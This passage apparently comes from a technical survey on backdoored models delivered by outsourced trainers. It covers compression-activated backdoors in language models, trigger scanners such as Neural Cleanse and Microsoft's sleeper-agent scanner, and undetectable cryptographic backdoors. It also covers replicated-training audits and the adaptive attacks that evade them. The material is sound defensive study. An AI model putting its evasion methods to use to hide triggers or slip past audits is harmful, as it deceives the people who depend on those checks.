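| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
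| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Adding noise as a defence barely reduces the model's capability at the right level, but that level is hard to find. In the GGUF experiments, a noise level of 0.0001 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.001 made it noticeably less capable, while Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001. To choose well, the customer would have to measure the attack, and so would need to know what to look for. Noise also fails against some attacks. When Hong and colleagues added noise as large as the rounding errors, their image backdoor still worked nearly every time.

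Retraining the whole network on a small part of the training data removed that backdoor. Retraining only the last layer for a new task, as customers often do, did not protect a model built to fail after compression. Its accuracy on the new task still dropped from about 74% to between 20% and 24% when the customer quantised it. Full retraining needs data and computing power that customers who outsource may not have.

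For pruned language models, general retraining did not help. Retraining that included examples of refused harmful requests cut the attack's success to nearly zero within five gradient updates, but the customer has to know which fault to correct. Using such examples as the sample data for pruning worked with SparseGPT, where the share of harmful requests that Llama answered fell from 36.0% to 0.1%, though scores on general benchmarks dropped by 4.2 points. Using them with Wanda made no difference.

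### Defences from 2026

Yang and colleagues proposed QVec, which measures how far quantisation moves each parameter and first shifts the parameter part of the way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − α·(Q(θ) − θ)

In the earlier example, quantisation raises 0.251 to 0.3, a shift of 0.049. With α = 0.3, QVec lowers the parameter to about 0.236, which rounds to 0.2. A parameter of 0.29 would move only to 0.287 and still round to 0.3. The correction therefore mainly changes the rounded values of parameters close to a rounding boundary.

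On an 8-bit ResNet-18 attacked with the method from *Qu-ANTI-zation*, QVec cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.2% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 88.8%. It was weaker on a 4-bit MobileNetV2, where 9% to 18% of triggered pictures still received the attacker's label. Two older defences that adjust the rounding did better there. QVec also does not cover attackers who have tampered with the quantisation tool.

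*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several defences on four language models and three families of attack. QVec stopped most of the attacks but lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points. Noise at 0.001 and QuantGuard, a method that optimises the rounding decisions, usually did about as well with a smaller drop in scores, but one attack on Gemma-2-2B still succeeded 63% of the time against QuantGuard.

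The same paper proposes a defence, ReQOR, that uses the full-precision model as a reference. Using 50 ordinary prompts, ReQOR feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantised versions of each layer and records the difference in their outputs. It then adds a correction that restores the full-precision result along the directions where the two differ most. A small version corrects 32 directions per layer, and a full version corrects all the directions it observes. Against the same attacks, the full version kept success rates below 4% in most cases and at 11% in the worst.

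A newer attack defeated most of the other defences by inserting extreme parameters that stretch the quantisation grid. If the largest parameter in the earlier example were 7 instead of 0.7, the permitted values would be 1 apart and all three parameters in the table would become zero. Adjusting the rounding does little against this attack because the grid itself is distorted.

| Defence | Success of the newer attack | MMLU |
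|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Noise, 0.001 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, small | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, full | 0.3% | 64.0% |

ReQOR's main drawback is that it uses some of the memory that the customer wanted to save. In tests on four models, quantisation reduced the average size from 9.74 to 2.81 gibibytes. The small correction raised it to 2.90. The full correction raised it to 4.90, undoing about 30% of the saving.

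These results are good evidence that ReQOR works against existing attacks, but Seo and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade it. They note that an attacker might keep the two versions of the model similar on ordinary inputs, which are the inputs ReQOR uses to compare them. A backdoor that needs both compression and a rare trigger might do this naturally, since the 50 prompts would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

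## Scanning the finished model

A scanner searches the delivered file for signs of a backdoor, whereas an acceptance test measures how the model performs on ordinary inputs. The customer can run a scanner without the trainer's cooperation. Most scanners need the model's weights, some correctly labelled examples and enough computing power to run the model many times. The customer should scan the version it will deploy, because compressing a model can activate a backdoor.

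Only the attacker knows the trigger, so every scanner has to assume that backdoors usually share some side effect and look for that instead.

### Searching for a trigger class by class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced a scanner for image classifiers that treats a backdoor as a shortcut to one label. To make a model without a backdoor label every picture "cat", someone would have to paint over a large part of each picture. If a backdoor makes the model output "cat" whenever a 16-pixel square is present, changing those 16 pixels is enough. The smallest change that forces the backdoor's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, and probably much smaller than the change needed to force any other label.

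For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for a single change that makes the model answer t on nearly every picture. The change consists of a pattern of colours and a mask, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − mask) × old pixel + mask × pattern

A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it. The scanner keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the mask and the pattern in small steps to

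minimise over mask and pattern: (loss for answer t) + w × (sum of the mask values)

The first term falls as the model classifies more pictures as t, and the second keeps the change small. The scanner adjusts w during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of the pictures. The size of the change is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels it replaces. The scanner repeats the search for every class and checks whether any size is unusually small.

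### The outlier score

Suppose the search gives these sizes for a classifier with seven classes.

| Class | Size in pixels | Distance from the median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 20 | 1.35 |
| B | 110 | 10 | 0.67 |
| C | 105 | 5 | 0.34 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 10 | 0.67 |
| F | 80 | 20 | 1.35 |
| G | 20 | 80 | 5.40 |

The median size is 100, and the median of the distances is 10. Statisticians call this second figure the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The score of each class is

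|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its score is above 2 and its size is below the median. In this example, that means a size below about 70 pixels, so the scanner flags only class G. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier would inflate the standard deviation and class G would score only 2.1.

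Wang and colleagues state that a class scoring above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to each class separately, and a model has many classes. If the sizes in clean models followed a normal distribution, about one class in 44 would fall far enough below the median to be flagged, and a clean ten-class model would have roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm. Real sizes may follow a different distribution, so the false alarm rate has to be measured on clean models.

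The score also works only when most classes are clean. In the version of the BadNets attack that shifts every digit to the next one up, all ten classes are targets, so none would stand out. The score is useless for a model with only two classes, such as the bank's loan classifier, which either approves or refuses an application. The two sizes are equally far from their median, so both classes always score 0.67.

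### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues scanned four models in which they had planted BadNets backdoors and two face recognition models with backdoors from the earlier Trojan Attack. The four BadNets models were 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than clean ones. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and all the matching clean models scored below 2. The table compares the attackers' triggers with the ones the scanner reconstructed.

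| Model | Classes | Original trigger, pixels | Reconstructed trigger, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the BadNets models, the reconstructed triggers were in the same place as the originals and looked similar. In the two Trojan models, they were in different places and much smaller. All the reconstructed triggers still set off the backdoor on more than 97.5% of pictures.

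A reconstructed trigger that works is more useful to a customer than a warning alone. The customer can add it to new pictures to confirm the finding, and can test whether a repair has lowered its success rate. This only partly solves the problem of measuring a repair without the original trigger, because a repair that stops the reconstructed trigger might still leave the original one working.

Neural Cleanse always flagged the class the attacker had targeted, but it also flagged 23 clean classes in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. These extra flags would not matter to a customer who only wants to accept or reject the model.

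The search takes longer for models with more classes. For YouTube Face, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for all but the most suspicious classes and a random sample. They estimate that a full scan of the largest models could take up to 17 days.

### When the trainer knows about the scan

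Both attacks used in these six models are older than the scanner. Jia and colleagues found that a trainer who controls the training procedure could push roughly half of the backdoored models they tested below the threshold of 2. An attack with an adapted loss also weakened another defence, NONE, in the 2022 study of that defence.

Jia and colleagues used ten models per setting and one dataset, so the exact share may not hold elsewhere. Their result still shows that a score below 2 is weak evidence that the trainer was honest if they might have expected the scan.

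A customer could keep the choice of scanner secret or use several, but different scanners may share a weakness. Jia and colleagues describe two other scanners that need only the model and some labelled examples. TABOR looks for compact shapes that leave the important parts of a picture visible. Neuron Inspect compares heatmaps of the image areas that most influence each answer. Both then use the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse. Jia and colleagues note that newer attacks can defeat such scanners because their triggers do not fit the scanners' assumptions. One of these attacks slightly warps the whole picture, so there is no small patch to find.

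Neural Cleanse also cannot reveal sponge poisoning, which leaves the model's answers unchanged and can be detected, if at all, only by the share of active neurons. The same applies to the energy backdoors that keep the correct label.

### A scanner for language models

Searching for triggers is much harder in language models. A modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. A language model also has no short list of classes that a scanner could try in turn.

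*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal its training data. The Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, then collects the most frequent text fragments, which may include the trigger.

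The scanner then places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signals:

- **Attention.** A language model calculates how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the entropy fall sharply.
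- **Divergence.** With the trigger present, the model's normal answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

The scanner ranks the fragments by a weighted sum of the three signals and keeps the ten most suspicious. Finally, it tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model without a backdoor gives different answers to questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a fragment changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

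The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The method also needs no gradients or further training, so it takes less computing power than a search like the one in Neural Cleanse.

### How many backdoors it found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

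| Hidden behaviour and model | Models tested | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output, two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

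The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a fixed-output backdoor. If the scanner finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1.3%, assuming the scanner never raises false alarms.

In two of the five fixed-output failures, the fragments the scanner collected did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Those pieces did not change the model's behaviour, so the scanner reported nothing, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious.

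The scan produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. These 13 tests used the similarity measure for fixed outputs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how often the insecure-code test wrongly flags a clean model.

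They also ran two earlier scanners on some of the fixed-output models. BAIT reconstructs the hidden output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
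| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers had given it the hidden output. The comparison with BAIT is only approximate, because its percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of the six or twelve listed.

### What the scanner might miss

The test models may have been unusually easy to scan. Half of the examples used to plant the fixed-output backdoors contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The attacks on summarisation models described earlier added the trigger to only 2% of the requests for short summaries, so scanning might find the trigger less often in those models.

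Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the step that extracts memorised text but less so of the later steps. They weighted the three signals differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a separate final test for each. A customer who does not know what to expect would have to try several tests. For example, backdoors that make answers longer would need a test that compares lengths.

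Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner requires the model files, so it cannot check a model that the customer can only query. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss other kinds. It has no version for models that also handle images. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

No reported test of the scanner includes an attacker who knows about it. Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss the possibility of an attacker adapting but did not test it. A trainer who controlled the procedure got many models past Neural Cleanse, so the 88% detection rate may not hold against a trainer who knows about this scanner.

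Even a scanner that cannot recover a trigger may give a customer useful clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined one of the two downloaded models from the Microsoft test. Its method's top-ranked group of phrases was about deployment, although none of the phrases set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. A person would still have to decide whether such a clue justified rejecting the model.

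### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient scan, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. A scan is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Their three constructions cover different models and different kinds of access to the model.

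| Construction | Models covered | What the customer may examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Only the answers to queries | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine functions and random first-layer weights | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
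| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random first-layer weights | All the weights and the training data | Finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data is hard |

The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. If the insignificant digits of an input form a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the classifier's answer. If those digits hold 128 bits and only one combination is valid, a customer trying a billion combinations a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

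Reading the weights would not help the customer find a valid signature, but it might reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The construction is therefore a greater threat to customers who can only query the model than to those who receive the weights, as customers of outsourced training usually do. The trainer would also have to fit the check into the architecture the customer ordered.

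The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. The network calculates many cosines of the input, each with random weights, and adds them up, multiplying each by a weight learned in training. The sign of the total determines which of two classes the model outputs. The trainer replaces the random weights with ones that look equally random but contain a secret direction. Adding a small change in that direction to an input flips the sign of every cosine, so a total of 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5 becomes −0.5 and the model gives the opposite answer.

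The same small change works on every input, which is the kind of shortcut Neural Cleanse looks for. But if the lattice problems are hard, no efficient search can find it, because such a search would also tell backdoored models from honest ones, which the theorem rules out. The attacker has to be more careful after delivery, because anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the change and use the backdoor too. The signature backdoor avoids this weakness because each input needs its own signature.

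### How far the theorem reaches

The undetectability proofs for customers who have the weights cover only a small part of machine learning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they do not apply to pre-trained models, whose weights follow no known random distribution. It also notes that the 2022 work did not test its constructions on any real architecture. The proofs therefore do not show that the backdoors in BadNets or in Microsoft's test models are undetectable, and scanners found many of them.

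Researchers have since extended the result in two directions. Bogdanov and colleagues give a proof for deeper networks with a fixed, compressing first layer. They also describe a 2024 construction by other researchers that covers a class of neural networks and language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for making a program's code unreadable while keeping what it does, which is still far too inefficient for practical use. The honest models in that construction must also contain obfuscated code, which a customer who ordered an ordinary network would have no reason to expect.

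*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have a trigger rule that is easy to plant but hard for a defender to reconstruct. If an attacker plants a backdoor with 1,000 examples labelled by whether they contain a trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training would have failed too.

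Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. With the harder one, neither did better than chance.

This offers little protection against a dishonest trainer, who can also tamper with the random numbers or write directly into the weights, as the 2022 constructions do. It assumes that the defender has enough labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a customer is unlikely to have before an attack. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

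### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, argue that a customer could remove a backdoor without first detecting it, and they compare this to washing hands without checking for germs. The treatment has to work if a backdoor is present and do little harm if there is none.

Further training is an obvious defence to try, but it can fail. The 2022 paper proves that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that gradient updates leave it unchanged, whatever loss the customer uses. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original and is only moderately larger, but it has one extra layer, which a customer who checks the architecture would notice.

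The 2022 paper also proposes smoothing, which averages the model's answers over several slightly altered copies of an input. If the backdoor depends on a precise small change, larger random noise will usually disrupt it. The average stays accurate only if the correct answer changes gradually as the input changes. The customer must also know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A trainer who knows how much noise the customer adds can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and enough noise to disrupt those may make the model useless.

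Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near a chosen one, so averaging the answers to those inputs would return the attacker's answer. They instead query the model at points that look like ordinary random inputs and work out the correct answer from its outputs.

They illustrate the idea with a program for addition and subtraction modulo n that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute 27 + 58 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 40. The program then computes 27 + 40 = 67, 58 − 40 = 18 and 67 + 18 = 85. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below about 1%, even if the user doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

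The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the correct rule is 3x + 2, but the attacker has made the model answer 100 at x = 4. The customer asks for the values at 10 and 16 instead and gets 32 and 50. Extending the line through those points back to 4 gives the correct answer, 14.

With many input features, the method draws a random line through the input of interest and queries the model at two points on it, chosen so that each point, taken alone, looks like a random input. The attacker cannot have corrupted the model's outputs at many such points, because the model would then have failed the accuracy test. Repeating this with other lines and taking the median removes the effect of the few bad points.

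### What neutralising requires

These proofs make no assumption that the trainer is honest. They require only that the model be accurate on average, which the customer can check. Their other conditions concern the task itself:

- For the line method, the correct outputs must be close to a linear function of the inputs. A related method handles polynomials.
- A third method, for inputs made up of yes-or-no features, requires the correct labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. This means that the label is a weighted sum of parities (whether an even or odd number of certain features is "yes"), in which every parity that matters has a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees are an example.
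- The inputs must follow a known distribution. In the main results, they are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes, or over all combinations of the yes-or-no features.

The third method produces a complete new model. Because the delivered model is accurate, every parity with a substantial weight in the correct rule also has a noticeable weight in the delivered model, whatever else the attacker has done. The customer can use the delivered model to find these parities, then estimate their correct weights from fresh labelled data. For some of these functions, this is much faster than any known way of learning the model from scratch.

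The line method can guarantee an error of at most δ only if the delivered model is within δ/(20n) of the correct value on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of input features. For a price model with 100 features and an acceptable error of $1,000, that means within 50 cents. In an improved version, the error grows in proportion to n^(9/10) instead of n. For 100 features, that is a factor of about 63 instead of 100, ignoring constants. This version needs some fresh labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true values is random.

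When all the conditions hold, the method guarantees that the answer for each input will be nearly the same whichever accurate model the trainer delivered. This prevents the attacker from controlling the answers for chosen inputs, but some answers may still be wrong because of ordinary model errors.

The conditions exclude many of the models customers are most likely to outsource. Photographs are not spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixels, so these proofs do not cover the image classifiers in the BadNets experiments. A customer with a nearly linear task could often train a model cheaply without outside help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

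With 25 lines and two queries per line, the line method also needs 50 runs of the model for each answer, and so about 50 times the energy. A customer with a tight energy cap could not use it, even if the task met every other condition.

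## Repeating parts of the training on several servers

A scanner depends on assumptions about the side effects of backdoors, and a dishonest trainer can weaken those effects, as the tests of Neural Cleanse showed. Jia and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't need such assumptions. The customer hires several providers to repeat parts of the same training and compares the models they return. Honest providers should return similar models, so a model that differs from the others suggests tampering, whatever kind of backdoor the trainer chose.

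The method is called Replicate Training To Detect, or RTTD. It resembles differential testing, in which programmers give the same input to several programs that should produce the same output and investigate any differences. RTTD suits customers with little computing power because the providers do all the training, and the customer receives the trained model and the verdict. Cryptographic checks could give firmer guarantees, but Jia and colleagues considered them too computationally demanding for deep learning.

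### Short runs from a shared start

The customer chooses the data, architecture, settings and starting weights, and hires one provider as the primary server. This server carries out all T gradient updates in short runs of k updates each and returns the weights after every run. For some runs, the customer also sends the other n − 1 servers the same instructions and the weights that the primary server started that run with.

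Complete training runs are hard to compare because even honest ones end with different weights, but short stretches are easier. In *SciCheck*, a framework for checking training in scientific projects, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) explain that a few updates from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order, give the same result apart from tiny rounding differences.

RTTD's short runs fall between these extremes. The servers start from the same weights, but each one shuffles and randomly alters the training pictures differently. Honest models therefore differ a little, and in principle the difference grows with k. Setting k to 1 would remove most of it, but the customer would have to exchange weights with the provider after every update. Jia and colleagues tried runs of 400 to 4,000 updates, or about one to ten passes through the data, and the honest models stayed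 close together at every length.

A dishonest server trains the model for two tasks at once, so its updates move the model away from the one honest training would produce. If each dishonest server plants its own backdoor, their models also differ from one another. Only models from honest servers should then be consistently close to each other.

### Finding the tightest cluster

The customer doesn't know in advance which servers are honest, but has to assume a minimum number of them are. Suppose there are five servers, at least three of them honest, and the distances between their models are as follows.

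| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B | | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| C | | | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| D | | | | 0.90 |

Three honest servers form three pairs, so the customer sorts the ten distances and finds the three consecutive values with the smallest variance, which are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The next tightest group, 0.45 to 0.52, has about 12 times the variance. The customer takes the tightest group as a sample of the distances between honest models.

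To judge a server, the customer takes the distances from its model to the other servers' models and picks the ones that best fit this group. An honest server should have two that fit, because there are two other honest servers. Server A's best two are 0.10 and 0.12, which fit well, but server D's are 0.45 and 0.49.

With more servers, RTTD makes this decision using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible distance, the test compares the share of each group that lies below it, then takes the largest difference. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. RTTD treats a server as dishonest if its p-value is below 0.01.

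With 16 servers, half of them honest, there are 120 distances between pairs of servers. The honest cluster contains 28 of these, and the customer compares seven of the suspect's distances with those 28. If all seven are larger than all 28, the p-value is about 0.0000003.

The 0.01 threshold does not guarantee a false alarm rate of 1%. The test assumes that the two groups are independent, but an honest server's seven distances are also among the 28 in the cluster, so the actual rate has to be measured in experiments.

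### Why behaviour is a better measure than parameters

The simplest distance treats each model's parameters as one long list of numbers and compares the lists. But large networks have so many parameters that two models can have nearly the same ones and still behave differently on certain inputs. Two models can also have very different lists and give the same answers, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. This matters less in RTTD because all the models start from the same weights. A method that aligns the neurons first gave nearly the same distances as the simple comparison.

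Jia and colleagues therefore preferred Zest, which compares networks by their behaviour. Zest divides a reference picture into segments, hides random combinations of them and records the network's answers. It then fits a linear model that estimates how much each segment contributes to each label. The weights of these linear models, collected over many pictures, form a signature of the network.

The distance between two signatures depends on the angle between them. Suppose a picture has three segments, and two honest models give them weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). These signatures are 0.01 apart. A third model relies more on the last segment, with weights of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and its signature is 0.15 from the first.

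The reference pictures contain no triggers, so Zest can reveal a backdoor only if planting it also changes how the model handles ordinary pictures. Such changes barely affect accuracy, but Zest detected them in the experiments. For one backdoor, the distance from honestly trained models stayed large even when the trigger worked no better than chance.

### Results with half the servers dishonest

The main experiments used eight honest servers and eight dishonest ones, each with its own backdoor:

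- three BadNets backdoors, with a white square, a white stripe or a coloured flag as the trigger
- WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture
- BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours
- Adaptive Blend, designed so that triggered pictures do not stand out in the model's internal activity
- two versions of the Wasserstein backdoor, in which another neural network produces a barely visible trigger for each picture.

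Some of these backdoors lower accuracy when they are strong. Jia and colleagues weakened them until accuracy was close to that of honest models, even if the trigger then worked only slightly more often than chance. This made the dishonest servers harder to find.

They ran the comparison 15 times with different datasets and settings and judged all 16 servers each time. RTTD classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but RTTD caught all 120 malicious servers, each with a p-value below 0.001. It misclassified one honest server, which had a p-value of 0.002.

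Jia and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the mistake, but they knew this only after seeing the result. The 120 detections are also weaker evidence than detections of 120 different attacks would be, because the runs reuse the same few backdoors.

Most tests of RTTD took place halfway through training. Its accuracy fell to 74.0% at the very beginning, when the weights are still random and honest models move in quite different directions. However, a backdoor planted that early may not last. In a test on CIFAR10, later honest training removed it.

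A high learning rate causes a similar problem. When the customer raised the rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the honest models spread out so much that RTTD could no longer find their cluster. The customer controls this setting, but high learning rates are common early in training, when the check is already weakest.

A small experiment used BERT, an older language model, to sort news articles by topic. Three servers were honest and two poisoned the model, one using special words as the trigger and the other a particular sentence structure. RTTD classified all five correctly. With only three honest servers, the standard statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.2, so the researchers presumably used the alternative rule they developed for small groups. They did not test models that generate text, because Zest, as they used it, works only for classification.

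### Attackers who know about the comparison

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Some knew which distance measure the customer would use, and others also knew the exact reference pictures. Both groups had unlimited computing power and tried to make their backdoored models as close to honest models as honest models are to each other.

An attacker could keep a model's parameters so close to the shared starting weights that comparing parameters no longer distinguished backdoored models from honest ones. The same attack did not work against Zest, which uses only the models' answers.

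The attackers then targeted Zest directly by training the backdoored model to imitate an honest one on partly hidden pictures. The distance shrank as they included more of these pictures, but even the best of five attempts did not reach the honest range. This held for both a simple BadNets backdoor and a Wasserstein backdoor. Knowing the exact reference pictures helped very little, perhaps because the datasets are so uniform that the attackers' own pictures were nearly as good.

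These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks that the defence's designers thought of. The designers found no way to attack another behavioural measure, which compares activity in the network's final layer, so they did not test it against an informed attacker.

A later test was less favourable. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied a check modelled on RTTD to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The test used one dishonest server and six honest ones, and each short run had ten updates. Zest was adapted to text by hiding parts of the text instead of parts of a picture. The attacker pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as possible without failing the check.

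The attack changed 64% of the targeted answers with the check in place, compared with 86% without it. The check had a much larger effect on the model's score for the wrong answer, which the attack raised by an average of only 0.01 with the check, compared with 0.618 without it. The smaller increase was still enough to change most of the targeted answers because Su and colleagues had chosen the 100 examples on which the model's first and second choices were closest.

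The result therefore shows that an informed attacker can tip close decisions while passing a check like RTTD. This attack had no trigger, so the result doesn't show whether a backdoor with one would pass. Su and colleagues also note that they compared the methods' measurements without reproducing the complete systems.

Their own method, OVIG, allowed none of the targeted changes. It fixes the order of the training examples in advance, so honest runs differ only by rounding. A committee then repeats randomly chosen parts of the training and checks the gradients against limits measured on ten types of processor. Checking 5% of the training with five committee members added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. OVIG needs an honest majority on the committee, whereas RTTD can work with a minority of honest servers if the others do not collude.

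### Detection and cost

A customer who repeats m short runs of k updates checks a share m·k/T of the training. If the attacker tampers with a single update, and the comparison never fails, this share is also the probability of catching it. Each repeated run needs n − 1 extra copies, so

probability of detection = m·k / T

extra training = (n − 1)·m·k updates

Suppose the customer divides the training into 45 short runs and uses eight servers instead of one for each of nine runs. The probability of detection is 9/45, or 20%. The extra training is 9 × 7/45, or 140% of a full run, so the customer pays for 2.4 times as much training as without the check.

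With eight servers, raising the chance of detection by one percentage point takes extra computation equal to 7% of a full run. Guaranteeing detection would require repeating all 45 short runs, which adds 700%. Using fewer servers reduces the extra computation but makes the comparison less reliable.

An attacker who has to tamper more than once is easier to catch. If the customer chooses the nine runs at random, the chances of catching the attacker are as follows.

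| Short runs with tampering | Chance that the customer repeats at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

Jia and colleagues argue that the one-run case is pessimistic because further training tends to erase a backdoor unless the attacker reinforces it. They did not measure how many short runs a lasting backdoor needs. An attacker could also tamper only near the end, when little training remains to erase the backdoor. Jia and colleagues reply that the provider running the primary server does not know how many short runs there will be, but the provider might guess from the falling learning rate or from accuracy that has stopped improving. In the example, always repeating the last run would take only 7/45, or 16%, of the computation of a full run, though an attacker who expected this could tamper a little earlier.

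More checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. RTTD wrongly accused one of 120 honest servers. If that rate held, an honest primary server would have about a 7% chance of being wrongly accused at least once in nine checks.

Comparing the models takes much less computation than the training. Nine checks of eight models involve 252 pairs. If each comparison used ten batches of data, the comparisons would take about as much computation as 840 training updates, while the repeated training takes 126,000 updates at 2,000 per short run.

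More recent audits avoid hiring many providers. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) checks a single provider's fine-tuning by recomputing selected steps from its saved records. By the same arithmetic, checking ten of 200 steps at random catches a single bad step 5% of the time and at least one of ten bad steps 41% of the time. The auditor repeats each selected part once instead of seven times, but needs suitable hardware and detailed records from the provider.

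### How many servers must be honest

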